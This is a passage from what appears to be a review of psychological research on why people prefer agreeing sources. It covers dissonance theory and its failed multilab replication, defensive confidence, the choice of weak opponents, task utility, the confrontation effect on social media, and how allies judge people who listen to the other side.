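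Hillman's results are consistent with those of Dorison and colleagues because the two sets of studies are about different kinds of bad feeling. Festinger's theory is about the discomfort of conflicting beliefs, and an article about how the other side is ruining the country can make a reader miserable without giving her any reason to doubt her views. Hillman's results count against the idea that people choose whatever will cheer them up, but they are compatible with the idea that people accept a worse mood to avoid being contradicted.

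The preference may also have a social motive, since people who feel rejected may be looking for company. It was stronger when participants learned that most people disagreed with them, and when other players left them out of a computer ball-tossing game. The game had nothing to do with anyone's beliefs, so a conflict between beliefs doesn't easily explain its effect.

Spreen and Jost (2026), in *Attitudes or Emotions as News Compasses*, offered 1,002 people in Germany news about migration that varied in stance (supportive, balanced or opposed) and tone (positive, unemotional or negative). Participants' attitudes to migration guided their choices more strongly and consistently than the emotions the researchers had induced. Negative feelings made people more likely to choose negative news, but positive feelings had no effect.

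Like Hillman's thesis, this counts against the idea that people use the news to repair their mood. But Spreen and Jost induced feelings about migration, not the discomfort of being contradicted about it. People's attitudes could guide their choices because opposing news would be uncomfortable or because they trust agreeing stories more. Comparing the influence of attitudes with that of emotions doesn't show which explanation is right.

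### Dissonance theory after the failed replication

The largest test of dissonance theory so far used induced compliance rather than a reading task. In induced compliance, experimenters get people to argue for something they oppose, in this case by writing an essay. According to the standard version of the theory, people who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and reduce it by moving their attitude towards the essay's position.

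Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested this in 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). They based the procedure on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had found a very large effect (d = 2.40) with only ten people in each condition. The new study recruited 4,898 students and included 3,822 in the main analysis. In most laboratories, students heard that their university might raise tuition fees. Some had to write arguments for the increase, some wrote them after a reminder that they were free to refuse, and some wrote about other policies.

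Freedom to refuse made no difference to students' support for the unpopular policy, which afterwards averaged 2.60 among those who had been free to refuse and 2.66 among those who hadn't (d = −0.03). Both groups were a little more favourable than the students who had written about something else, who averaged 2.14. The instructions had worked, because students who were free to refuse did feel freer than those who weren't.

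Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, whether or not they had a choice. This supports Festinger's original idea that inconsistency is unpleasant, which didn't yet emphasise free choice. But discomfort didn't explain the change in attitude. Among the students who freely argued for the policy, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to it. The students who hated the policy most may have found the essay the most unpleasant to write and been the hardest to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues point out that they hadn't designed the study to trace the role of feelings.

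Critics objected that the students in the low-choice group still felt moderately free, at 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 9, and so may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies had low-choice groups who felt even freer, yet were still taken as support for the theory. They agree that one failed replication doesn't disprove dissonance theory, because it tested only one kind of experiment. But they also found that 104 induced-compliance studies averaged about 17 people per condition, when a study needs about 86 to have a good chance of detecting an effect of typical size in social psychology. None of the earlier studies had registered its plans in advance.

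The failed replication weakens dissonance theory's explanation for why people prefer agreeing sources, particularly the role it gives to free choice. It doesn't cast doubt on the preference itself, because none of the 39 laboratories offered students a choice of articles, and the preference would stand even if dissonance theory were wrong. Fischer and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Frey and Wicklund in which people were more selective after a decision they had made freely. That finding now needs a large replication. It also matters for the evidence on commitment, because researchers often treat a freely chosen position as a sign of commitment.

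The older experiments connecting the two subjects can't make up for this. Sleegers and colleagues list Cotton and Hieser's 1980 study of dissonance and selective exposure among the induced-compliance studies with just eight people per condition.

Four studies by Fischer and colleagues come closer to measuring discomfort. People who had used up their self-control on an earlier task became more selective, apparently because they found opposing information more unpleasant. But those studies rely on the idea that self-control runs down with use. Sleegers and colleagues cite a multilab test of that idea to show that hundreds of experiments don't necessarily amount to strong evidence.

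Dorison and colleagues' work correcting people's forecasts of discomfort is better evidence that discomfort affects what people choose to read. However, it concerns discomfort people expect to feel, whereas Festinger's theory is mainly about discomfort they already have.

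## Confidence in one's arguments and the choice of weak opponents

Defensive confidence, a reader's belief that she can defend her views, should partly determine how unpleasant she expects an opposing article to be. A coffee roaster who has a reply to every opposing study she has heard of can read the next one calmly, while a roaster without replies would rather avoid it.

A reader may expect to win an argument because she thinks her own case is strong or because she thinks her opponent's is weak. Confidence in her own case may lead her to take on a strong opponent and lose, but if she picks weak opponents, she is unlikely to learn anything from them.

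### Measuring defensive confidence

For *The Role of Defensive Confidence in Preference for Proattitudinal Information*, Albarracín and Mitchell (2004) interviewed activists, students and other people around Gainesville, Florida, about what it was like to have their views attacked. They wrote 24 statements based on the interviews and kept 12. People rate how well each statement describes them on a scale from 1 to 5. A typical one is "During discussions of issues I care about, I can successfully defend my ideas."

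Students with high scores tended to be confident public speakers (a correlation of 0.47), to form opinions about most things (about 0.45), and to worry less about what others thought of them. The scale measures how well people think they argue rather than how well they do. Its correlation with verbal intelligence was only 0.14, though the vocabulary test used to measure verbal intelligence is a poor measure of debating skill. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.83 between two sessions two weeks apart.

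In a second study, 146 students rated how well they could defend their views on six topics, including abortion, gun control and the national standing of the university's football team. Students who felt able to defend their views on one topic tended to feel the same about the others, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. Albarracín and Mitchell conclude that defensive confidence is a general trait. But a single underlying factor explained only about half of the variation, so someone could feel confident on one topic and not on another. The experiments on reading choices nevertheless used general confidence rather than confidence about the issue at hand.

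### Who chooses the opposing text

The third study tested whether defensive confidence affects what people want to read. Forty psychology students filled in the scale and then took part in an apparently unrelated project for a fictitious Bureau of Sociology Education Research. They expected to read about abortion or euthanasia and then discuss it in a group. For each topic, they rated their interest in a text by supporters and a text by opponents, and ranked the two. They gave their own attitudes only afterwards.

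Albarracín and Mitchell then correlated students' attitudes with which side they wanted to read. The correlation would be near 1 if attitudes fully determined that preference, zero if they made no difference, and negative if students preferred the opposing side. Among students with below-median defensive confidence, the correlation was 0.80 for abortion and 0.85 for euthanasia. Among the more confident half, it was 0.35 and 0.28.

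Albarracín and Mitchell take it as a sign of open-mindedness that both correlations for the confident students were statistically nonsignificant. But each half contained only about 20 students, so the 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.35 runs from about −0.11 to 0.69. The confident students may have had no preference or quite a strong one. The difference between the confident and unconfident students is better supported, since it was significant for both topics.

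Confident students might differ from unconfident ones in many other ways, so the fourth study manipulated confidence. In it, 75 students were asked to imagine writing a letter about an episode in their lives. Half recalled a time when they had felt sure they were right and thought nothing could change their mind. The others recalled a time when they had doubted whether they were right and thought anyone could change their mind. All then chose between texts on abortion. The correlation between attitude and preference was 0.69 among those who had recalled doubt and 0.36 among those who had recalled confidence.

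A fifth study, with 193 students, measured confidence at the start of the semester and offered the texts later, to separate the confidence scale from the choice. The correlations were 0.54 among the unconfident students and 0.30 among the confident ones, whose preference for agreeing texts was clearly significant this time. The confident students' correlations were positive in all three studies, between 0.28 and 0.36, so defensive confidence seems to weaken the preference for agreeing sources without reversing it.

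The students in the fifth study also rated what they expected from each text. They generally expected to argue more effectively against the opposing text than against the agreeing one, and to feel surer of their own attitude after reading the agreeing one. Both differences were larger among the unconfident students. The result for arguing is puzzling, because people who doubt their ability should expect less success against the other side. The two expectations statistically accounted for much of the link between confidence and choice. Students' expectations that a text would be strong, or would make them feel smart or valued, did not.

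This suggests that confident students weren't simply dismissing the opposing text as weak. However, the estimates for expected strength and expected success in arguing were similar (−0.10 and −0.13), though only the second was significant. The students also gave their expectations after making their choice, so some of their answers may be justifications for it.

### Why feeling safe can lead to a change of mind

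In the earlier studies, students only said what they would like to read. In the fifth, students received a text on each side of the abortion debate, tore out the one they didn't want, and read the other. Both texts contained strong arguments, for example that legal abortion reduces illness and death among women (in favour) and that the embryo is a human being (against).

Confident students' attitudes were less stable, with a correlation of 0.37 between attitudes before and after reading, compared with 0.70 among unconfident students. This was apparently because the confident students read the opposing text more often. When Albarracín and Mitchell took account of which text people had read, defensive confidence no longer significantly predicted change, though their test of this explanation just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055).

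A further analysis suggests that the confident students defended their views better than the unconfident ones. For the same kind of exposure, the unconfident students ended up closer to the opposing text's position. But the confident students encountered opposing arguments more often.

Confident people can resist an opposing text better and still be persuaded more on average if they are more likely to read it by choice. In an invented example, the text moves a confident reader 2 points towards the other side and an unconfident reader 3 points. If 40 percent of confident people and 20 percent of unconfident people choose to read it, the average movement is 0.8 points among the confident and 0.6 among the unconfident. If a teacher assigns the text to everyone, the averages become 2 and 3. Defensive confidence makes people easier to persuade only when they choose their own reading, and only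 if it increases their exposure enough to outweigh their greater resistance.

The stability correlations also measure persuasion only indirectly. A low correlation means that people's positions changed relative to each other, but some people could have become more extreme in their original view. The questions asked before and after reading also differed, which would lower the correlation even if nobody had changed their mind, although it is not obvious why this would affect confident people more.

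Albarracín and Mitchell acknowledge that the irony depends on the quality of the opposing arguments. Weak arguments usually leave readers unmoved or strengthen their original view. The roaster may change her mind if she opens a good but alarming study expecting to refute it, but not if she opens a crank's blog post. The students could choose only which side to read, and the opposing text was always strong. In everyday life, readers can also choose which opposing arguments to read, including weak ones.

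### Ability to argue or certainty of being right

These studies used introductory psychology students at one university. All three choice experiments were about abortion, and only one also covered another topic. Students in the first experiment expected to discuss what they read, and the later two used similar procedures. Confident students may therefore have chosen the opposing text partly to prepare for an argument they looked forward to, and might not choose it when reading alone at home.

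A more serious problem is that the letters in the fourth study may have changed more than how well people felt they could argue. Remembering a time when you were sure you were right could also make you more certain in general. In a separate test with 38 people, the confident memory raised their belief that they could defend their attitudes, from 4.74 to 6.90, but Albarracín and Mitchell don't report testing whether general certainty changed too.

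They make a very similar objection to Canon's 1964 experiment, in which people who thought they had done well on an intellectual problem were less selective. They point out that Canon's feedback was about whether people could find correct answers, not whether they could defend their attitudes. In the figures compiled by Hart and colleagues, Canon's confident participants preferred agreement less than the unsure ones did, by about 0.8 standard deviations. This was the largest such effect among the older experiments that compared only two levels of confidence.

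Two other old experiments suggest that doubt makes people avoid opposing sources more than confidence makes people seek them. In Micucci's 1972 study, people with low self-esteem strongly preferred agreeing sources (d = 1.04), while those with moderate and high self-esteem slightly preferred opposing ones, to almost the same degree (−0.29 and −0.30). If confidence attracted people to opposing sources, the high group should have preferred them more than the moderate group did. In a 1986 experiment by Frey, Stahlberg and Fries, anxious people who had received a low score very strongly preferred agreeing sources (1.32), but anxious people with a high score had no such preference (−0.07). Less anxious people fell in between, at 0.50 after a low score and 0.31 after a high one. Anxiety seems to have mattered mainly when people had just received bad news about themselves.

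The meta-analysis does not include the 2004 experiments, so they are separate evidence that confidence can reduce selectivity. But they don't show which kind of confidence reduces it, and later studies have extended the idea more than they have repeated the original test.

Albarracín, Wang and Albarracín, in *Do Confident People Behave Differently?*, tested the idea outside the laboratory with a 2006 American election survey that asked 675 people how successfully they could defend an opinion if they wanted to. Partisans who felt better able to defend their opinions were more likely to vote for another party's candidate for the House of Representatives. We would expect this if they had been listening to the other side and finding some of its arguments convincing.

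The House result is weak evidence, because only about 30 of the 332 voters in the analysis defected, and the same analysis of Senate elections found no link. The House analysis also appeared to show that strong partisans defected more often than weak ones, which is odd enough to make its result less trustworthy. Respondents with more defensive confidence paid more attention to politics but didn't spend more time on the news. The survey had no questions about the slant of that news, so it couldn't test whether these respondents were exposed to more opposing views.

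Albarracín and colleagues found that defensive confidence was virtually unrelated to how strongly people identified with their party (a correlation of 0.03). They mention this only as a check, but it may be the most useful result for selective exposure. Being a strong partisan evidently doesn't make Americans more confident in their ability to argue, though commitment and confidence may often go together on an issue someone has argued about for years, as in the roaster's case.

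*How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility Shape* studied attitudes towards antidepressants and psychotherapy in a representative German sample. People with low confidence in their attitudes were more likely to choose blog posts that agreed with them. Their attitudes also moved further in the direction they already leaned, but only when the sources were credible. The researchers had expected confident people to become more extreme, and suggest that doubt and credible criticism together made a "double threat".

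The German participants' choices match those of the students in the 2004 experiments, even though the topic was different and the sample was far more representative. But the study concerned confidence in the attitude itself, so it doesn't show that the ability to argue explains the choices. Its results also conflict with some earlier findings, such as Brechan's, in which people who were sure of their attitudes were more selective. *Attitude confidence and source credibility in information foraging with social tags* discusses this disagreement and adds that online information seems to make people overconfident, because they mistake having access to it for knowing it. A reader might therefore feel able to defend her view with evidence she hasn't read.

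General certainty can also reduce people's interest in information of any kind. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* describes a study in which French participants judged whether news headlines about democracy, social justice and ecology were true. They could then pay a small fee to see or avoid information that confirmed or debunked the headline. Participants wanted the information more when they were less confident in their judgement, especially if they thought the headline was false.

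The participants in this study faced a different choice from those in 2004, so the results only appear to conflict. The French participants could find out whether they were right, whereas the American students chose which side's argument to read. People who are certain see little reason to check whether they are right, but if they also feel able to defend their view, they see little reason to avoid opposing arguments. The roaster could be certain enough not to look up new research on coffee and still be happy to read a critic's article if a customer hands her one.

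### Picking opponents who are easy to beat

People who doubt their own arguments can still read the other side safely if they choose weak opposing arguments. Lowin tested this in 1967 by letting supporters of the two candidates in the 1964 American presidential election order campaign brochures by post. The supporters were more interested in opposing material when its arguments looked easy to refute. In 1975, Kleinhesselink and Edwards played students arguments about legalizing marijuana through static, which the students could clear by pressing a button. The students made more effort to hear opposing arguments that were easy to refute than ones that were hard to refute.

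The same idea predicts that people defending a view will prefer strong arguments from their own side and weak ones from the other. A strong argument for their view is reassuring, but a weak one is embarrassing and may even raise doubts. For example, a bad defence of coffee might make the roaster wonder whether there are any good ones.

In another experiment, from 1969, Lowin offered people sources who were either experts or novices. According to effect sizes compiled by Hart and colleagues, participants preferred sources who agreed with them when both sides' sources were experts (d = 0.52 for confident people and 0.64 for unsure people). They preferred opposing sources when both sides' sources were novices (d = −0.50 for confident people and −0.18 for unsure people).

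People preferred a novice who disagreed with them to one who agreed. A wish to avoid weak allies and meet weak opponents explains this better than a general lack of interest in novices, which would only bring the preference for agreement close to zero. But two experiments that Bosotti reported in 1984 only partly support this explanation. In one, the preference for agreement fell from 0.70 with high-quality information to −0.26 with low-quality information. In the other, it hardly changed (0.38 and 0.40).

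Experiments in which both sides have equally good sources also can't show how much of the effect comes from the opponent, but Frey's 1981 experiments can, because they varied each side's expertise separately. If people like weak opponents, replacing an expert opponent with a novice should reduce the preference for agreeing sources. That happened in only one of four comparisons, where the preference fell from 0.50 to 0.23. In the other three it rose, by between 0.11 and 0.25. Participants seem to have been less interested in an opponent who didn't know the subject.

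Expertise may be a poor measure of how easy someone is to refute. A reader who sees only a name and a title doesn't know whether a fifteen-year-old's argument will be weaker than an economics professor's, but she does know that the professor is more likely to tell her something useful. In the marijuana experiment, students could hear how weak the arguments were. The preference for weak opponents may therefore depend on people sampling the argument before they choose, as they do with a headline or a short clip.

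Defensive confidence should affect how strong an opponent a reader will accept. Suppose, as a rough model, that she thinks her chance of answering an opposing article is

$$p = \frac{A}{A + S}$$

where A is the strength of her own arguments, as she sees it, and S is the strength of the article. If she opens an article only when she has at least a 75 percent chance of answering it, S can be at most a third of A. A reader who rates her own arguments at 3 will face opponents up to a strength of 1, and one who rates them at 9 will face opponents up to 3. Confidence raises the limit, but even the confident reader leaves out the opponents who are a match for her.

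On this model, confidence should matter most when opponents are strong, because almost anyone can face weak ones. Lowin's 1969 results fit this prediction poorly, since confidence lowered the preference for agreeing sources by 0.12 when the sources were experts and by 0.32 when they were novices. Neither difference is large, and both may be due to chance. A better test would measure defensive confidence and then let people choose among opponents whose arguments vary in strength. The 2004 experiments offered only one opposing text per topic, so they couldn't show whether confident people choose stronger opponents or only more of them.

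The usual measure of selective exposure would not show the difference. In the hypothetical example below, two readers can choose from twenty articles, five of each type, and both mark five agreeing and five opposing articles.

| Articles chosen | Strong agreeing | Weak agreeing | Strong opposing | Weak opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who wants to learn | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Reader who wants to win | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

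The first reader has seen the best arguments on both sides, while the second has compared the best of her own side with the worst of the other. A count of agreeing and opposing articles misses this difference and gives both readers a score of zero, which would normally mean that they have no bias. The second reader now thinks she has heard her opponents' case, whereas she would have known she hadn't if she had read nothing by them.

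A reader can also choose weak opponents without meaning to protect herself. Weak opponents may be easier to read, more entertaining, or more common in the places she looks. She may even believe they are the best the other side has to offer, since people who are sure of a view can find it hard to recognise a good argument against it. Researchers therefore need a measure of an argument's strength that doesn't depend on the reader's opinion, such as ratings from people who haven't taken a side.

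Refuting weak opponents could make people more confident in a view than the evidence warrants. Albarracín and Mitchell cite experiments in which Tormala and Petty described a message as strong or weak and then got people to resist it. The description didn't affect how extreme people's attitudes were afterwards, but those who thought they had resisted a strong message became more certain of their attitudes. If the roaster refutes a crank whom she mistakes for a leading critic of coffee, she may give herself credit for answering much stronger arguments than she did.

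Such victories may also prepare her for better critics. In experiments that McGuire and Papageorgis published in 1961, people who had first defended a common belief against a mild attack held on to it better when a stronger attack came, even if it used different arguments. One such belief was that it is good to brush your teeth often. People had rarely heard anyone question these beliefs, so the result may not apply to politics or to someone who has argued about coffee for years.

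Albarracín and Mitchell suggest that repeated successes could build defensive confidence. Someone who has beaten many weak opponents might then feel ready for a strong one, and read the argument that changes her mind. Nobody in their experiments made a series of choices over time, so this is a guess. For her mind to change this way, she would have to come across a strong opponent and keep reading once she notices that she is losing.

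### Strong views that go with reading the other side

When people browse freely, different kinds of attitude strength seem to go with different reading habits. In 2009, Knobloch‐Westerwick and Meng reported an experiment with 156 participants in two computer sessions. In the first, participants gave their views on a range of political issues, including the four the experiment studied, and said how certain they were and how important they thought each issue was. The computer also timed their answers, since a fast answer suggests an accessible attitude, one that comes to mind easily.

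In the second session, participants browsed an online opinion forum with eight articles, one for and one against a position on each of the four issues. Software unobtrusively recorded which articles they opened and for how long. Participants clearly preferred articles that agreed with them, spending 36 percent more time on these than on opposing articles, but they still spent about 42 percent of their reading time on the opposing ones.

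Participants who were more certain of their views read more agreeing articles, as did those who regularly followed the news. Participants were more likely to choose opposing articles if they thought the issue was important, had accessible attitudes (ones that come to mind quickly), were interested in politics or identified strongly with a party. Supporters of conservative parties also chose more opposing articles. A measure of attitude strength that combined certainty and importance could have missed both effects because they ran in opposite directions.

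The finding on certainty conflicts with the 2004 experiments only if being certain of a view is the same as feeling able to defend it. A reader who is certain of her view may see no reason to spend time on an article she thinks is wrong. Knobloch‐Westerwick and Meng measured certainty but not defensive confidence, so their experiment can't show whether participants who were certain and felt able to defend their views behaved differently from those who were certain but didn't feel able to.

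The finding on importance is harder to explain. If people avoid opposing sources because being wrong would be painful, they should avoid them most on the issues they care about. But importance isn't quite the same as value relevance, since a tax reform can matter to someone only because of what it will cost her. Caring about an issue may also make people curious about what the other side is saying, and an accessible attitude may make it easier to think of replies.

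None of this shows that the participants were open to persuasion. The software could record that a strong partisan spent two minutes on an opposing article, but not whether she was considering its argument or looking for mistakes. The experiment also didn't compare strong and weak opposing articles, so it doesn't show whether these readers would have chosen the strongest ones available. The people who read more of the other side were interested in politics, attached to a party and concerned about the issues. They are also the most likely to argue about politics with others, which gives them a practical reason to know what the other side will say.

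## Debates, decisions and audiences: when opposing sources are useful or costly

A coffee roaster who has agreed to debate a hostile doctor on local radio has a good reason to read the doctor's articles, even if she dislikes them, because she needs to know what the doctor will say. If the station has only invited her to talk about why she loves coffee, she can ignore the doctor and look up points in coffee's favour. She is equally committed and confident in both cases, but she needs the information for different purposes.

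Psychologists call this "information utility". Hart and colleagues define it as how far people can use information to make good decisions. In practice, they counted one side as more useful if it would help participants more with an upcoming task.

### Preparing to speak

In Canon's 1964 experiment, which also manipulated confidence, some participants expected to debate an issue and others expected to present their own view. Expecting a debate shifted preferences toward opposing material by about 0.9 standard deviations among both confident and unsure participants. However, only the confident ones ended up preferring opposing sources. Unsure participants who expected a debate still had a weak preference for sources that agreed with them, compared with a very strong preference among those who expected to present their view.

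Jonathan Freedman's 1965 follow-up added participants with no task, who had virtually no preference. Expecting a debate moved people about 0.3 towards opposing sources, and expecting to present their own view moved them about 0.3 towards supporting ones. Freedman found no effect of confidence, so Canon's result about purpose has held up better than the one about confidence.

Unlike a debater, someone who has to argue for the other side has little need for arguments supporting her own. In Hillis and Crano's 1973 study on abortion, some participants had to prepare a talk in favour of their own position and others a talk against it. Seven of the eight groups leaned towards material that supported the talk they had to give, and the eighth, mildly pro-life people preparing a pro-choice talk, had no preference. People with strong attitudes adapted their choices to the task at least as much as people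 with milder ones, so strong views on a moral issue didn't stop them from choosing the other side's articles when they needed them.

Smith, Fabrigar, Powell and Estrada (2007), in *The role of information-processing capacity and goals in attitude-congruent selective exposure effects*, studied the opposite case, in which people need their own side's arguments. In their first experiment, a goal of expressing their attitude raised people's preference for agreeing articles from 0.21 to 0.87. In an either-or choice, that is equivalent to picking the agreeing article about 83 percent of the time instead of about 59 percent.

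The table shows the effect sizes that Hart and colleagues calculated for these experiments. A dash means that the experiment had no such condition.

| Participants | Expected to debate or argue the other side | No task | Expected to express their own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon, confident | −0.55 | – | 0.32 |
| Canon, unsure | 0.23 | – | 1.14 |
| Freedman, confident | −0.27 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Freedman, unsure | −0.29 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
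| Hillis and Crano, strongly pro-choice | −1.26 | – | 1.12 |
| Hillis and Crano, mildly pro-choice | −1.26 | – | 0.83 |
| Hillis and Crano, strongly pro-life | −0.51 | – | 0.73 |
| Hillis and Crano, mildly pro-life | 0.00 | – | 0.73 |
| Smith and colleagues, first experiment | – | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Smith and colleagues, second experiment, short of time | – | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Smith and colleagues, second experiment, not short of time | – | 0.15 | 0.26 |

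The last two rows limit what the first experiment by Smith and colleagues can show, because everyone in it was under time pressure. In the second experiment, which varied the pressure, wanting to express a view made a large difference only for people in a hurry. Someone about to speak may choose material that supports her and leave the rest until she has more time. In a 1963 experiment by Sears and Freedman, expecting to express a view made no real difference (0.35 with and without it among less committed people, and 0.11 against 0.17 among more committed ones).

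Debates don't always produce a preference for opposing sources either. In 1967, Clarke and James compared people who expected a debate with people who expected a discussion. Both groups preferred agreeing sources, the debaters slightly more (0.47 against 0.31). The issue touched people's values, unlike the issues Canon and Freedman used, but that may not explain the result, since Hillis and Crano's participants read the other side on abortion. Perhaps, on value-laden issues, people will read an opposing source if they have to speak for that side, but think they can debate without it.

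The pooled result of −0.39 includes five groups that expected a debate, and their simple average is about −0.08. Hillis and Crano's four groups that had to argue the other side average −0.76. So expecting a debate seems to remove the preference for agreement more than it reverses it. People clearly prefer opposing sources mainly when their own side's material is almost useless to them, which is rare outside a classroom or a law court.

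### Decisions that can still go wrong

Opposing information can also help someone avoid a serious mistake. In 1968, Lowe and Steiner had participants choose between potential dates. Some expected to go on the date, and others knew they wouldn't. Once the choice was final, those expecting a date preferred unfavourable information about the person they had picked (−0.53), while the others preferred favourable information (0.28). The first group could no longer choose someone else, but they may have wanted to know the worst before spending an evening with a stranger.

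If people want criticism because they can act on it, they should want it most while they can still change their minds. A 1984 experiment by Frey and Rosch fits this. When the articles contained new information, people who could still reverse a decision had only a slight preference for agreement (0.15), while people who couldn't had a very strong one (1.19). When the information was old, the preference was about the same whether the decision was final (0.73) or not (0.72), presumably because people had already taken that information into account when deciding.

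But the pattern doesn't hold across the literature. In their main analysis, Hart and colleagues found about the same preference for supporting information whether decisions were reversible (0.37) or final (0.36). With a stricter method, they found more selectivity when people could still change their minds (0.47 against 0.32). They suggest that people who can still change a decision keep its drawbacks in mind, which increases dissonance. The roaster who can still get out of her lease has more use for an alarming study than one who can't, but she may also find it harder to stop worrying.

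People who decide on someone else's behalf have less to lose personally from criticism. In two experiments by Jonas and Frey in 2003, people deciding for themselves leaned towards agreeing sources (effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.63), while advisers had almost no preference (−0.13 to 0.10). Advisers do their job badly if they overlook a drawback, but finding one needn't make them feel foolish about their own past choices.

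### Anxious voters and likely losers

Most people have less reason to look at opposing information in politics, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. Valentino and colleagues (2009) found that anxious people searched in a more balanced way only when they also had a practical use for information about the other side. In Frey, Stahlberg and Fries's earlier experiment, the threat was to people's opinion of themselves, and anxious people who had just received a low score strongly preferred agreeing sources. By contrast, a worried voter who will soon have to discuss the candidates can address her worry by learning more.

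An election can also make the other side's plans relevant by putting that side in power. Knobloch-Westerwick and Kleinman (2012) found that before the 2008 American presidential election, supporters of the side that was likely to lose were more willing to read opposing articles than supporters of the favourite were. They had reason to read them because they could expect to live under the other side's policies for four years, while the favourite's supporters could ignore plans that were unlikely to be carried out.

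However, the likely losers in 2008 were Republicans, and Knobloch-Westerwick and Meng had already found that supporters of conservative parties chose more opposing articles. Researchers can't separate the effect of expecting to lose from the effect of being a Republican without comparing 2008 with an election that Democrats were expected to lose.

### Commenting on the other side's posts

Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz named people's tendency to engage more with social media posts they disagree with than with those they agree with the "confrontation effect". *The confrontation effect revealed* (Dolan, 2024) describes their studies. In the first three, they paid Facebook to show American liberals and conservatives posts for or against gun control, Obamacare or President Trump. Users were more likely to click and comment on posts that opposed their views. Liberals, for example, engaged more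 with posts that supported Trump than with posts that criticized him.

Mochon told Dolan that in some cases users were four times more likely to engage with a post they disagreed with. According to Tulane University's *Rage clicks*, more than 500,000 Americans saw the posts. The ratio doesn't measure how common such reactions were, though. Most people scroll past an advertisement without commenting, so a fourfold difference may involve few people. Facebook also decides which members of a target group see an advertisement, so the people who saw the opposing posts may have differed from those who saw the agreeing ones.

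The online experiments don't have the second problem. In one experiment, 1,001 people saw a tweet in favour of vegetarianism and a tweet against it, and could comment on either. Both vegetarians and meat eaters were more likely to comment on the tweet that conflicted with their diet. Another experiment showed 802 people tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and asked some whether they wanted to comment and others whether they wanted to see more from the same source. Disagreement made people more likely to want to comment but less likely to want to see more from the source.

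Mochon and Schwartz think outrage causes the effect. The newsletter of the journal that published the studies describes this outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust at other people (OBHDP, 2024). In an experiment with 803 people, the effect appeared for vaccines but not for smartphone brands. On Facebook, posts about gun control that called for action drew more reactions from opponents than posts that only gave information. In the last experiment, 400 people read a tweet by Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Among those who disagreed with the tweet, people who could reply felt less outraged afterwards than people who couldn't.

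An unpleasant feeling such as anger can therefore lead people either to avoid opposing views or to respond to them, depending on whether they expect the feeling or already have it. Someone who expects a post to anger her has a reason not to read it. Once she has read it and is angry, replying may make her feel better.

Buder and colleagues tested this contrast between reading and replying with a single set of comments about alternative medicine. They asked 58 students how much they wanted to read more about each comment and 60 others how much they wanted to reply to it. Each standard deviation increase in disagreement lowered the wish to read more by 0.27 points on a four-point scale and raised the wish to reply by 0.20 points. In a separate experiment, students wrote replies, and coders who rated all 553 found that replies to opposing comments mostly expressed disagreement.

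The students who could reply were most eager to answer opposing comments they considered poor, and showed no such tendency with comments they considered good. Older experiments found a similar interest in easily refuted arguments. But the students rated quality only after saying how much they wanted to reply, so they may have given a comment a low rating because they had already decided to attack it.

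### Whether reading to argue counts as seeking dissent

People who reply to an opposing post haven't necessarily sought it out. In nearly all of these studies, researchers or Facebook showed people the post before they chose whether to reply. Their replies show how they react to disagreement, but their unwillingness to follow the author is better evidence of what they would choose to read. By that measure, the confrontation effect is compatible with an ordinary preference for sources people agree with.

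Following an author is an imperfect measure too, because other people can often see whom someone follows. Participants may have declined to follow an opposing author to protect their reputation, or because one angry reply had put them off.

Canon's participants chose between sources before reading them, and many of those expecting a debate chose opposing ones. This counts as seeking out opposing views even if they only wanted to win, because an opposing article contains the same evidence whether someone reads it to learn from it or to refute it. Albarracín and Mitchell's confident students, who expected to discuss what they read, seem to have changed their minds more often because they chose the opposing text more often.

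A debater's purpose affects which parts of an opposing article she reads. She looks for claims that her opponent will make and for mistakes in them, and may skip a qualification that wouldn't help her in the debate. She also has no reason to keep reading once the debate is over. The experiments on utility measured a single choice, so we can't tell from them whether a task that makes people read the other side affects what they read the following week.

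### How allies judge people who listen to the other side

Reading an opposing source can also affect what other people think of the reader. If the roaster's fellow café owners see her with the doctor's book, they may admire her fairness or wonder whose side she is on. Two sets of experiments on American politics seem to have produced opposite results.

In *Seek and Ye Shall Be Fine*, Heltzel and Laurin (2021) ran six studies asking 2,421 North American adults and students what they thought of political allies who tried to hear from and understand their shared opponents. Participants liked allies more if they sought out opposing views, and the average effect across all the data was large (d = 0.83). They thought such allies were tolerant, cooperative and rational. Their liking fell, but rarely disappeared, if the ally was less committed to the shared cause or wanted to hear views that seemed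 especially illegitimate. Participants worried that listening would give those views credibility, or that the ally might adopt them.

Hussein and Wheeler (2024) found that being receptive to opposing views often harmed a person's reputation. In their seven main experiments, 5,286 people judged others who took steps to learn about an opposing view. Stafford explains in *The costs of being open-minded* that participants usually thought less of these people, even if they had only followed a social media account or read an article from the opposing side.

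Hussein and Wheeler attribute the conflict to differences in whom people listen to. Participants judged people harshly for being receptive to a source from the opposing party, because they applied their stereotypes of that party to the source. For example, many people who favour higher taxes would approve of a woman who wants to understand the case for lower taxes, but might judge the same woman harshly for following a Republican senator, who belongs to a group they dislike.

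This explanation fits much of what Heltzel and Laurin found. Their participants also became less enthusiastic when an ally listened to views they considered illegitimate, and people probably assume that a stereotyped opponent holds more of those views. The British Psychological Society's digest describes a "sweet spot" in which an ally tries to understand opponents without seeming likely to join them. But the two sets of findings don't fully agree, because Heltzel and Laurin's participants also knew that the views belonged to their political opponents, and still mostly liked the people who sought those views out. How vividly a study describes the opponent may matter as much as the opponent's party. An experiment could test this directly by keeping the ally, the action and the argument the same and varying only what participants knew about the source.

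Politicians may have more to lose by engaging with opponents. In two studies in Heltzel (2023), *Actual and anticipated reactions to engaging with and dismissing political opponests*, American senators got more likes and retweets for tweets that dismissed opponents than for tweets that engaged with them. Yet most people in Heltzel's other studies preferred engagement. The mismatch arises partly because much of the approval on Twitter comes from a small group of very active users with more extreme attitudes than everyone else. Other users also gave feedback that didn't match their own preferences.

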